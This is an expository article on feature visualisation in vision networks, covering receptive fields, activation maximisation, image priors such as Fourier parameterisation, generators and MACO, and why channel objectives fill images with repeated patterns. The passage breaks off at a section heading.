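# Repeated patterns in feature visualisations: why activation maximisation does not show where a unit responds

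## What is a feature visualisation, and what would it mean for one to localise?

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that makes one chosen part of a trained vision network respond strongly. Researchers produce it by optimisation, starting from noise. They compute how the response would change with each pixel, adjust the pixels to strengthen the response, and repeat this a thousand times or more. They read the result as a picture of what that part of the network detects. Such images are a common tool in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

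Many feature visualisations either repeat one motif, such as an eye or a patch of fur, across the whole frame or surround a central pattern with texture that contributes little to the response. A viewer can often name the motif and still not know which part of the image the network responded to. Localisation means showing which part of an image causes a response.

### Layers, channels and receptive fields

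A convolutional network turns an image into a set of class scores through a sequence of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The layer slides every filter across its input, computes a weighted sum at each position and sets negative sums to zero. Many layers also pool, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. For example, the network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, takes a colour image 224 pixels square. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, and each filter produces a 55 by 55 grid of responses after pooling.

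A neuron is one number in that stack of grids, the response of one filter at one position. A channel is the set of all neurons that share a filter, here 3,025 of them, and the grid of their responses to a given image is the channel's activation map. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a channel that detects vertical edges detects them anywhere in the image. Later layers apply filters to the maps below them and respond to more complex things. Zeiler and Fergus found corners in the second layer, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards in the fifth. The last layers of their network have no grid, and each neuron in them connects to every value in the layer below. The network ends with one raw score per class, the class logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. "Unit" here means any single response that one can maximise, whether of a neuron,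 a channel, a logit or some combination of them.

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them $s_l$ positions at a time, the width in pixels after $L$ layers is

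$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first convolution has width 7 and stride 2, and the pooling after it has width 3. A neuron after the pooling therefore has a receptive field 1 + 6 + 2·2 = 11 pixels wide. Receptive fields widen quickly with depth. Araujo and colleagues give 195 pixels for the top of AlexNet and 483 for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image.

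Pixels near the centre of a neuron's receptive field usually influence it more than those near the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the neuron's response with respect to that pixel. They proved, under simplifying assumptions about the weights, that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve, because central pixels reach the neuron through many paths and outer ones through few. The width of the region with substantial influence grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to that number. A deep neuron may therefore depend formally on the entire image but in practice mostly on the middle of its field, with a wide margin of pixels that have only a small effect.

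### Activation maximisation

The idea of a preferred stimulus comes from neuroscience. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to the experiments in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at certain orientations. With an artificial network a researcher has access to every weight, and can compute a preferred stimulus instead of hunting for one. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this method and named it activation maximisation. If $a(x)$ is the response of the chosen unit to the image $x$, the method looks for

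$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a(x)$$

while the weights stay as training left them. The usual way to search is gradient ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The derivative has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, which gives how fast the response rises as that value increases, and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Back-propagation computes this derivative just as it computes the gradients for training, but here each step changes the image while the weights stay fixed.

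Erhan and colleagues added a constraint, $\lVert x\rVert = \rho$, which fixes the overall intensity of the image. Without it, the response of even a simple linear unit could grow without limit as the image became more intense. They started from random pixels, rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples, and stopped when the response was barely rising. Their networks were not convolutional and used small images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. To their surprise, nine random starts for the same unit mostly led to the same pattern. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one optimum. They doubted that a unit in a network for large images could be summarised so simply, though they expected convolutional versions to do better.

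For convolutional networks trained on photographs, maximising activation alone mostly produces high-frequency noise, so nearly all later work adds an image prior, a constraint that steers the result towards natural-looking images. Even when the optimised image is legible, it is an extreme case. In May 2026, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* applied the technique to a model that predicts human brain activity, and the optimised image produced a predicted response in a face-selective area about four times as high as the response to a portrait photograph.

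### What to maximise: a neuron, a channel or a logit

Much of how the image looks depends on the choice of $a(x)$. Let $A_{ijc}(x)$ be the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ of channel $c$, in a layer whose maps have $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and let $S_k(x)$ be the logit of class $k$.

| Unit | Objective | What the objective fixes about position |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $a(x) = A_{ijc}(x)$ for one chosen $i, j$ | One place in the image |
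| Channel | $a(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{ijc}(x)$ | Nothing: every position counts equally |
| Class logit | $a(x) = S_k(x)$ | No place named; the later layers determine how position matters |

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) set out these options and used the channel objective for most of its images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses the spatial average shown in the table. A channel objective rewards a pattern wherever it occurs, while a neuron objective rewards it at one place only. Optimising a channel objective therefore usually leads to imprinting, an image full of copies of the same pattern. Because the channel objective is so common, many of the visualisations people have seen contain these copies.

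To visualise a class, one can maximise either its logit or its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised $S_k(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $S_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and the second term penalises intense pixels. They avoided the softmax probability, $e^{S_k}/\sum_m e^{S_m}$, because an optimiser can raise it by lowering the other logits without raising $S_k$. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were poor. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits but were less sure why; the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. However, Nguyen and colleagues observe that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit will probably also raise the "impala" logit, since the two antelopes look alike, and they recommend the softmax for seeing what is unique to a unit.

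The same method can be applied to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the similarity between a layer's activations and a vector that represents a concept such as "car" or "pool table". Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and have no sliding filters. For these models, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats each hidden dimension, pooled over all patches, as a channel.

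### Why optimise an image when photographs are available?

A simpler way to learn what a unit detects is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest responses. Erhan and colleagues noted that only part of each input may produce the response, and that it is hard to tell which part by inspection. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the picture alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters. The natural guess can also be wrong. Zeiler and Fergus found that the top-scoring patches for one channel in the fifth layer of their network seemed to have little in common until they projected the activations back onto the pixels, which showed that the channel responded to the grass in the background.

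Searching also requires a pass over the whole dataset, which may not contain the photograph needed to answer a question about a unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still gives both problems as practical reasons to prefer optimisation.

The main argument for optimisation, made by Olah and colleagues, is that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes appear with dogs' faces in photographs, so it is hard to tell an eye detector from a face detector using photographs alone. An optimiser that starts from noise should add a face around the eye only if the face raises the response.

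Zimmermann and colleagues raise two doubts about feature visualisation. The priors that make the images legible may also shape their content, and a function's maximum does not describe the function. Olah and colleagues concede much of the first point, noting that a stronger prior makes the image more realistic but increases the risk that misleading correlations return. One of their examples illustrates the second point. An optimised image with eyes and downward curves suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several images and pushed them to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better description. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

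A more basic problem for localisation is that separating the causes of a unit's response from features that merely accompany them does not rank the causes, and a viewer needs that ranking to know where the unit responds. Gradient ascent changes every pixel whose derivative is not zero, however small the derivative, and small changes add up over many steps. The absence of a face from the optimised image is some evidence that the unit does not need one, but a face that does appear may account for half of the response or for a hundredth of it.

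### Two meanings of localisation

In one sense, a feature visualisation would localise if it showed which of its own pixels drive the unit. If a neuron's visualisation contained an eye, some fur and a stretch of vague texture, the viewer would be able to see that, say, the eye produces nearly all of the activation. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) notes that such images give no way to distinguish areas that strongly influence a neuron from areas that do so only marginally. It adds that visualisations of whole channels avoid this problem because they fill with copies of what the neurons respond to strongly. That seems too generous, because even when every region matters, a viewer still cannot tell where one instance of the pattern ends or which part of the instance is essential.

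The other question is which part of a given photograph the unit responds to. A feature visualisation shares no coordinates with any photograph, and Simonyan and colleagues note that their class images are not specific to any particular image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives the example of a picture of an iguana that excites several class logits at once. Each logit's visualisation is an exemplar of its class, but it is hard to relate any of them to the iguana.

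An attribution map is a different kind of object. It takes a unit and a given image and assigns each part of that image a score for its contribution to the response. Simonyan and colleagues introduced one in the same paper as their class images. They approximate the class score near the photograph by a linear function and score each pixel by the size of the derivative, taking the largest over the three colours:

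$$M_{ij} = \max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right| .$$

A high score marks a pixel where a small change has a large effect. The maps carry information about position, since a procedure built on them located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network was trained without location labels. Zeiler and Fergus tested location more directly by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording how far the response fell at each position. The location they found depended on which unit they measured. In a picture of a car, one channel responded most to the lettering on the bodywork, while the class output depended most on the wheel.

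For the iguana, the attribution maps mark the regions that matter to each logit but don't show what in those regions excites it. Computing a gradient map of the visualisation itself adds little. When Simonyan and colleagues' objective has converged, its derivative is zero, so $\partial S_k/\partial x = 2\lambda x^*$. The gradient at each pixel is then proportional to the pixel's own value, measured from the average training image, and the map reproduces the picture. For a linear unit this would be enough to show which pixels matter, because the pixel values are proportional to the weights. For a deep unit, the derivative describes only tiny changes around the optimum, not the effect of removing a region. The relation also depends on that particular penalty. Olah and colleagues used other priors for most of their images, and in those the strength of a colour may be unrelated to its importance.

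For photographs, current work often uses a unit's activations to mark where it responds in dataset images. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) pairs top-scoring images with overlays in which redder regions have higher activation, and *NeuronEye* (2026) masks the regions that do not activate the unit. Both show locations in the original photograph, which a synthetic image cannot do. These locations are still coarse in a deep convolutional layer. Araujo and colleagues report that neighbouring cells in the final map of ResNet-50 have centres 32 pixels apart, and that each can respond to anything within a field 483 pixels wide.

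## Why does activation maximisation need an image prior, and how do the main priors work?

Gradient ascent on raw pixels reliably raises a unit's response, but the image it produces is usually illegible. In a typical case, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and maximised the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine coloured static. Olah and colleagues could not remove the static by tuning the step size. If they ran the optimisation for long enough, some of what the unit detects tended to appear, but high-frequency patterns still dominated the image. High-frequency patterns are those whose colours change sharply from one pixel to the next, while low frequencies are gradual changes across large areas.

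### Where the noise comes from

The static is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice but a network changes its answer. The procedure for making them is almost the same, except that the ascent starts from a photograph instead of noise. If it starts from a photograph of a school bus, it can end at an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich". An unregularised feature visualisation is in effect an adversarial example that didn't start from a photograph. If so, networks trained to resist adversarial examples should give cleaner images, and Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that the patterns are rarer in such networks.

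The gradient itself seems to be part of the cause. Many convolutional and pooling layers have a stride greater than one, so their windows skip positions. If a window is 3 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, every second pixel along a row lies in two neighbouring windows and the pixels in between lie in only one. In two dimensions, a pixel lies in one, two or four windows, depending on its row and column. Back-propagation adds up the contributions from all the windows that contain a pixel, so the gradient tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a regular grid. Olah and colleagues found these checkerboard patterns in the gradient of every strided layer and thought they were an important part of the explanation, but not all of it.

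If this explanation is right, units near the input should be less affected, because their gradients pass through fewer layers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports that visualisations of the early convolutional layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, were clear without any regularisation. This fits the explanation but doesn't settle it, since early layers also respond to simpler things.

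The noise also depends on how many parameters the optimiser can adjust. When *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* maximised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area, a greyscale image reached 0.339 and a colour image 0.343. The colour image had three times as many parameters, which the optimiser used to add a fine, tinted texture to the face. The two scores are nearly equal although the colour image is visibly noisier, so a researcher cannot use the activation alone to decide which image to trust.

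### Penalising rough images

The simplest image prior is a penalty $R(x)$ that is large for images unlike photographs:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that this is the same as looking for the most probable image under a density proportional to $e^{a(x)-\lambda R(x)}$. Every penalty is therefore an assumption about which images are likely before one has looked at the network. With no penalty, all images are equally likely, static included.

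The squared norm $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which Simonyan and colleagues used, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the average training image. In each step it shrinks the whole image by a constant factor:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

This restrains extreme pixel values, but it shrinks smooth and rough patterns equally. Total variation is aimed at the roughness itself, by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, computes it as

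$$TV(x) = \sum_{c}\sum_{p}\sqrt{d_{\text{below}}(p,c)^2 + d_{\text{right}}(p,c)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the three colours and $p$ over the pixels, and the two terms $d$ are the differences in that colour between a pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels adds to this sum at every pixel. One sharp vertical edge across the image adds to it only once per row, so the penalty can tolerate a few edges, though at a price.

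Blurring needs no explicit penalty. In each step the researcher blurs the image slightly and then adds the gradient:

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

with $r$ a Gaussian blur. To see what this does, think of the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A blur multiplies the strength of each wave by some factor $b$, close to 1 for slow waves and close to 0 for fast ones. If the gradient pushes a wave by the same amount $g$ in every step, its strength settles at $\epsilon g/(1-b)$. A slow wave with $b = 0.99$ builds up to 100 times a single step, while a fast wave with $b = 0.1$ never gets much beyond one step. Olah and colleagues describe blurring as equivalent to a squared penalty on each frequency, scaled according to the frequency.

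Both methods suppress real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves strong edges, helps a little. Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. High frequencies then grow slowly, but they can still appear if the gradient keeps pointing towards them.

### Random transformations

A different approach is to demand that the image still excite the unit after small random changes. The objective becomes an average over transformations $\tau$, such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale:

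$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big].$$

In practice, the researcher applies one random transformation to the image at each step, computes the unit's response to the result, and backpropagates the gradient through the transformation to the original image.

Adversarial static tends to depend on the exact alignment of pixels with the network's strides, so a shift of one pixel can destroy its effect but not that of an eye or a patch of fur. If a unit's response is a weighted sum of pixels, averaging it over many shifted copies of an image is equivalent to blurring the unit's weights, which cancels out their fine detail. This is only an analogy for a deep unit, but Olah and colleagues found that even slight transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a prior against high frequencies. Deeper networks generally need more and larger transformations.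 Apart from reducing noise, random shifts may also affect where patterns settle and how often they recur.

### Optimising Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours

Penalties and transformations leave the image as a grid of pixels. One can also build the image from other parameters and optimise those, as long as the gradient can pass through the construction. This is a parametric image prior. The commonest version uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has one complex coefficient, which records its strength and position. Let $z$ be the array of numbers to optimise and $w$ a fixed weight for each frequency. The image is then

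$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $\odot$ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. A sigmoid function usually follows, to keep the pixel values between 0 and 1. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) gives the weights explicitly. For an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels and a wave with $f_u$ and $f_v$ cycles per pixel in the two directions,

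$$w_{u,v} = \frac{1}{\max\!\left(\sqrt{f_u^2+f_v^2},\; \frac{1}{\max(H,W)}\right)^{\alpha}} .$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how steeply the weights fall with frequency, and the maximum in the denominator prevents division by zero for the uniform background.

In an image 224 pixels square with $\alpha = 1$, a wave with one cycle across the whole image has a weight of 224, and the fastest wave along a row, with half a cycle per pixel, has a weight of 2. The weight multiplies the gradient that reaches $z$, then multiplies the resulting change in $z$ on the way back to the image. For equal gradients in the image, plain gradient ascent therefore moves the slow wave 112², or about 12,500, times as far as the fast one. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size to each parameter, largely cancels the first multiplication, leaving a ratio of about 112.

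*Feature Visualization* justifies the scheme as a way of decorrelating the data. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, and this correlation is much the same everywhere in the image. When a correlation does not depend on position, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated. Scaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy also makes them comparable in size.

A pixel with a lot of red usually has a lot of green and blue as well, and the Fourier transform does not remove this correlation. Olah and colleagues measured it in the training set and removed it with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the covariance matrix of the three colours as $\Sigma = LL^{\top}$. The optimiser works on three independent channels $u$, and the displayed colour is $Lu$. A step along one channel then changes red, green and blue together, roughly as they vary together in photographs.

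It is debatable whether the Fourier parameterisation counts as a prior. None of its weights is zero, so it can still produce every image, and the best image is the same as before. It changes the path and speed of the search. But a deep network's response has many local maxima, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that a new parameterisation changes how likely the search is to end at each of them. Olah and colleagues found evidence on both sides. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests it may just be slow. But the Fourier parameterisation reduced high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off.

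### The 2017 recipe

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from a single recipe, which combines the Fourier parameterisation, decorrelated colours and random transformations. The optimiser is Adam, with a learning rate of 0.05 and 2,560 steps. In every step the recipe transforms the image in this order before computing the response:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
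2. Shift it by a random amount of up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop away the padding.

The list has no total variation penalty or blur. The network was GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. The code was released as a library called Lucid. Later papers often call this recipe the Fourier method.

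### Images drawn by another network

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Running it on every position of a grid produces an image, at any resolution. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* uses one as an image prior. The gradient passes from the vision network to the pixels and from there to the CPPN's weights $\theta$, which are the only things that change:

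$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_{\theta_t})}{\partial \theta_t}.$$

Each weight in a CPPN affects the whole image, so broad shapes emerge first and details later. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same coordinates, so they tend to get similar colours. Unlike the Fourier parameterisation, a CPPN of limited size cannot produce every image. This restriction is visible in the results, which look like paintings made with beams of light. Their style depends heavily on the CPPN's depth and activation functions, which are unrelated to the unit under study.

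A CPPN starts with no knowledge of photographs. In 2016 Anh Nguyen, Alexey Dosovitskiy and others replaced hand-made rules with a generator trained on them, a method that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail in their later survey. They took the part of CaffeNet that turns an image into 4,096 numbers, called the encoder $E$, and trained a generator $G$ to reverse it, so that $G(E(x)) \approx x$ for ImageNet photographs. The training also included an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones and the generator learns to fool it. With $G$ then frozen, activation maximisation searches for a code $h$ in place of an image:

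$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; a(G(h)) - R(h).$$

Here $R$ is a small squared penalty, and the method also clips the code to keep it in a realistic range. Each step in $h$ changes many pixels in a coordinated way, and the search covers only images that the generator can produce. The results had more natural colours and more coherent objects than those of any earlier method, but little variety. A follow-up method learned a prior for the code as well and added noise to every step, which increased variety.

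Recent versions use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt, which a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion turns into an image that should activate the chosen neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* dispenses with the prompt. At every denoising step it pushes the image in the direction that raises the unit's activation. Its aim is to sample from

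$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)},$$

where $p$ is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. Four people and two AI models rated sets of these images for 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model, on a scale from 1 to 4 for how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The human raters gave an average of 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO, a method without a generator, and 1.95 for a method based on prompts. The average activations were similar, at 16.2, 16.5 and 15.3.

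### What came from the network and what from the generator?

A trained generator makes the images legible because it has learned what objects look like, but this also makes them hard to interpret. If a visualisation shows a complete bird, the unit may respond to the whole bird, or only to the beak, with the generator adding the rest because beaks appear on birds. Fel and colleagues consider the unit's and the generator's contributions impossible to separate. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* raises the same concern for models that predict brain activity, where faces in the images might come from what a generator has learned about faces rather than from the model's tuning.

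Nguyen and colleagues, whose survey covers their own generator method, accept that a powerful prior carries a higher risk of misleading images. To test how rigid the generator was, they trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped and visualised it with a generator trained on normal photographs. The images came out in the swapped colours. The same generator could also produce blurry and cut-up pictures. When they searched for images that would make a captioning network output a sentence about a bird on a branch, they got branches without birds. The network had the same fault on a real photograph, where its caption still included the bird after they had erased it.

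These tests show that the image depends on the network and not only on the generator. They don't help much with an individual image, because a viewer who sees a beak and a wing still can't tell which of the two was needed to activate the unit. The 2016 generator may also be biased towards CaffeNet, because it learned to invert that network's features. The survey mostly visualises the same network, and it lists such bias among the open problems.

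*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that a given level of activation leaves much of an image's content undetermined. In one experiment, a diffusion model was guided by both the activation of one feature and a score for how well the image matched a fixed text. Across four images, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the text score rose from 4 to 41, and the content changed markedly. Since all four images activated the feature about equally, the differences between them came from the text.

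Hand-made priors leave traces too. Total variation, for instance, produces overly smooth images whatever the unit responds to. A smoothness penalty can blur the scales of a fish, but it cannot add a fish the way a learned prior can. According to the diffusion method's paper, a prior built from natural images may favour natural-looking pictures and miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural.

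### MACO: fixing the strengths and optimising the phases

Fel and colleagues wanted legible images of large modern networks without using a generator. The 2017 recipe had worked on older architectures but gave noisy images on networks such as ResNet50V2 and vision transformers, however many transformations they added. To find out why, they used the recipe to make ten visualisations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, maximising the logits of a vision transformer. They averaged the strengths of the Fourier coefficients over all the images and found far more energy at high frequencies than in the ImageNet training photographs. They didn't see this with older networks such as LeNet and VGG, and they suggest that the low-frequency weights are no longer enough for very deep models.

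That fits how the weights work, since they slow the growth of high frequencies without limiting how large they can get. The high-frequency noise appeared even though the patches of a standard vision transformer do not overlap, and so cannot produce the uneven overlap that causes checkerboards. Strided windows therefore cannot be the only source of the noise.

MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, sets a limit. It writes each Fourier coefficient in polar form,

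$$z = a + ib = r e^{i\varphi},$$

where the magnitude $r$ is the strength of the wave and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests lie. For every frequency, MACO fixes $r$ at the average over a set of natural images $\mathcal{D}$, usually ImageNet:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big].$$

A researcher computes this average once and can reuse it for any unit. Only the phases remain free, which halves the number of parameters:

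$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

In each step the algorithm combines the fixed magnitudes with the current phases, applies the inverse Fourier transform to obtain an image, randomly transforms that image, and measures the unit's response. Back-propagation then carries the gradient through the pixels to the phases, and the optimiser adjusts the phases. MACO also stores the pixel gradients and makes an opacity mask from them. Each coefficient can only move around a circle of radius $r$, which shifts its wave sideways without changing the wave's amplitude.

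MACO fixes the image's intensity separately at every frequency, whereas Erhan and colleagues fixed only the total intensity. It needs no penalty weight $\lambda$ and uses two transformations instead of the ten in Lucid's standard set. One adds uniform noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel. The other takes a random crop, on average 25% of the image, and enlarges it. MACO uses the optimiser NAdam, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 1.0 and only 256 steps.

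Fel and colleagues justify the choice of phase by citing psychophysical work which indicates that people rely much more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. The literature is less uniform than this suggests, since the title of one paper they cite calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process". The disagreement hardly matters for suppressing noise, because fixing the magnitudes suppresses it regardless of how people perceive images.

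They compared MACO with the 2017 recipe and with optimisation in pixel space, using 500 visualisations of ImageNet classes. The plausibility score measures how far a visualisation lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the distribution of visualisations is from that of photographs, so lower is better for both scores.

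| Method | Plausibility, ViT | Plausibility, ResNetV2 | FID, ViT | FID, ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1,097 | 1,248 | 242 | 313 |
| Fourier recipe | 1,817 | 1,837 | 258 | 318 |
| Pixels | 1,920 | 1,933 | 269 | 346 |

Both scores measure closeness to photographs, which MACO partly builds in by copying the spectrum of photographs, and its gain on FID is small. A third test, which depends less on the method, counted how often six other classifiers recognised the intended class in the images. For images made from ResNetV2, the rates were 82% to 97% with MACO and 20% to 64% with the Fourier recipe. For the vision transformer, they were 48% to 84% with MACO and 25% to 62% with the Fourier recipe. Other classifiers would be unlikely to recognise an image so often if it only exploited the peculiarities of one network.

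Making the images more legible lowers the activation they reach. On FlexiViT, another vision transformer, MACO's images reached an average logit of 5.1. Without the random crops and the noise, they reached 11.7 but were less like photographs by both scores. For the Fourier recipe, removing the transformations raised the logit from 3.2 to 12.4 and again made the images worse. The images researchers end up showing are therefore not the unconstrained maximum that activation maximisation nominally looks for.

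The fixed spectrum can also hide what a unit detects. A unit that detects very fine stripes would respond most strongly to an image with unusual strength at one high frequency, but MACO cannot make that frequency stronger than it is in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, and that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

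The MACO paper describes its method as free of any "parametric prior image model", using "parametric" only for learned generators. In the broader sense used here, an image prior is parametric if it builds the image from parameters other than pixels, so the scaled Fourier transform, the CPPN and MACO all qualify. MACO also takes its magnitudes from a dataset, but it learns only a single average strength for each frequency. These averages contain no shapes, so the objection to generators applies much less to MACO.

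### Which recipes are still in use

Older priors are still used alongside newer ones. In December 2025 Flovik visualised features of a ResNet-18 by optimising pixels directly, with a squared-norm penalty, total variation and random transformations. The transformations were close to those of 2017: 16 pixels of padding, shifts of 8 pixels, random scaling and rotation, and a final crop. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features at a time. The visualisation of a "golf ball" feature starts as noise, then shows vague circles, and then objects with a dimpled surface.

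The Fourier parameterisation is also common. Zhu and Cangelosi adopted it in August 2025 for the same reasons that Olah and colleagues had given. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* used it in May 2026, with 3,000 steps on decorrelated colours, although its main results use greyscale. It stores coefficients only for a 64 by 64 grid and fills the rest of a 256 by 256 spectrum with zeros, so the finest detail cannot occur. In June 2026, *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* combined Fourier coefficients with a squared penalty on their size and an absolute-value penalty on the pixels, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴. The pixel penalty is meant to produce dark backgrounds, so the darkness around a pattern in those images is not evidence of the unit's preference.

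MACO has become a standard choice for larger models and a baseline for newer methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* used it to represent activation maximisation on DINOv3, where it often left high-frequency artefacts. Fixing the magnitudes therefore does not remove the noise from every network. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) ran MACO for 512 steps on several ResNets and vision transformers to visualise the neurons behind a classifier's decision. They left its other settings unchanged and noted that it tends to fill images with repeated patterns.

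## Why does maximising a unit fill the image with copies of one pattern?

When the unit is a channel, patterns repeat because the channel applies one detector at every position and the objective averages the responses. An image with ten copies of a pattern therefore usually scores higher than an image with one. Repeated patterns also appear with methods other than MACO, and they would appear even without an image prior. A neuron objective has a different fault, which is that its images do not show which of their parts matter.

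### How copies add up in a channel

Because a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere, moving the image moves the activation map with it. Let $s$ be the distance in pixels between the centres of neighbouring neurons, and let $T_s x$ be the image $x$ shifted $s$ pixels to the right. Away from the borders,

$$A_{i,j+1,c}(T_s x) = A_{i,j,c}(x).$$

A pattern that excites one neuron of a channel therefore excites the next one just as strongly after a shift of $s$ pixels. Suppose that one copy of the pattern on a blank background produces a total response $v$, summed over all the neurons it affects, and that the background alone produces none. If the image contains $m$ copies, far enough apart that no neuron's receptive field touches two of them, the channel objective is

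$$a(x) = \frac{m\,v}{HW}.$$

The score grows in proportion to the number of copies. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the objective as a sum over rows and columns instead of an average, which only multiplies the score by the constant $HW$.

The number of copies stops growing when adding another would mean changing pixels that existing copies need. If two copies are close together, the receptive field of a neuron centred on one also covers part of the other, which may lower the neuron's response. Another copy raises the average only if it increases some neurons' responses by more than it reduces others'. The average could equal the highest response of a single neuron only if one image maximised every neuron's response at once, which is usually impossible because their receptive fields overlap.

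*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains the repetition by pointing out that every pixel has several neurons whose receptive fields are nearly centred on it. Wherever the optimiser changes the image, some neurons are well placed to respond, so no part of the image serves only as background. In the last layer of ResNet-50, the receptive field centres are 32 pixels apart, so any pixel away from the borders is within 16 pixels of the nearest centre both horizontally and vertically.

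### An example with twelve pixels

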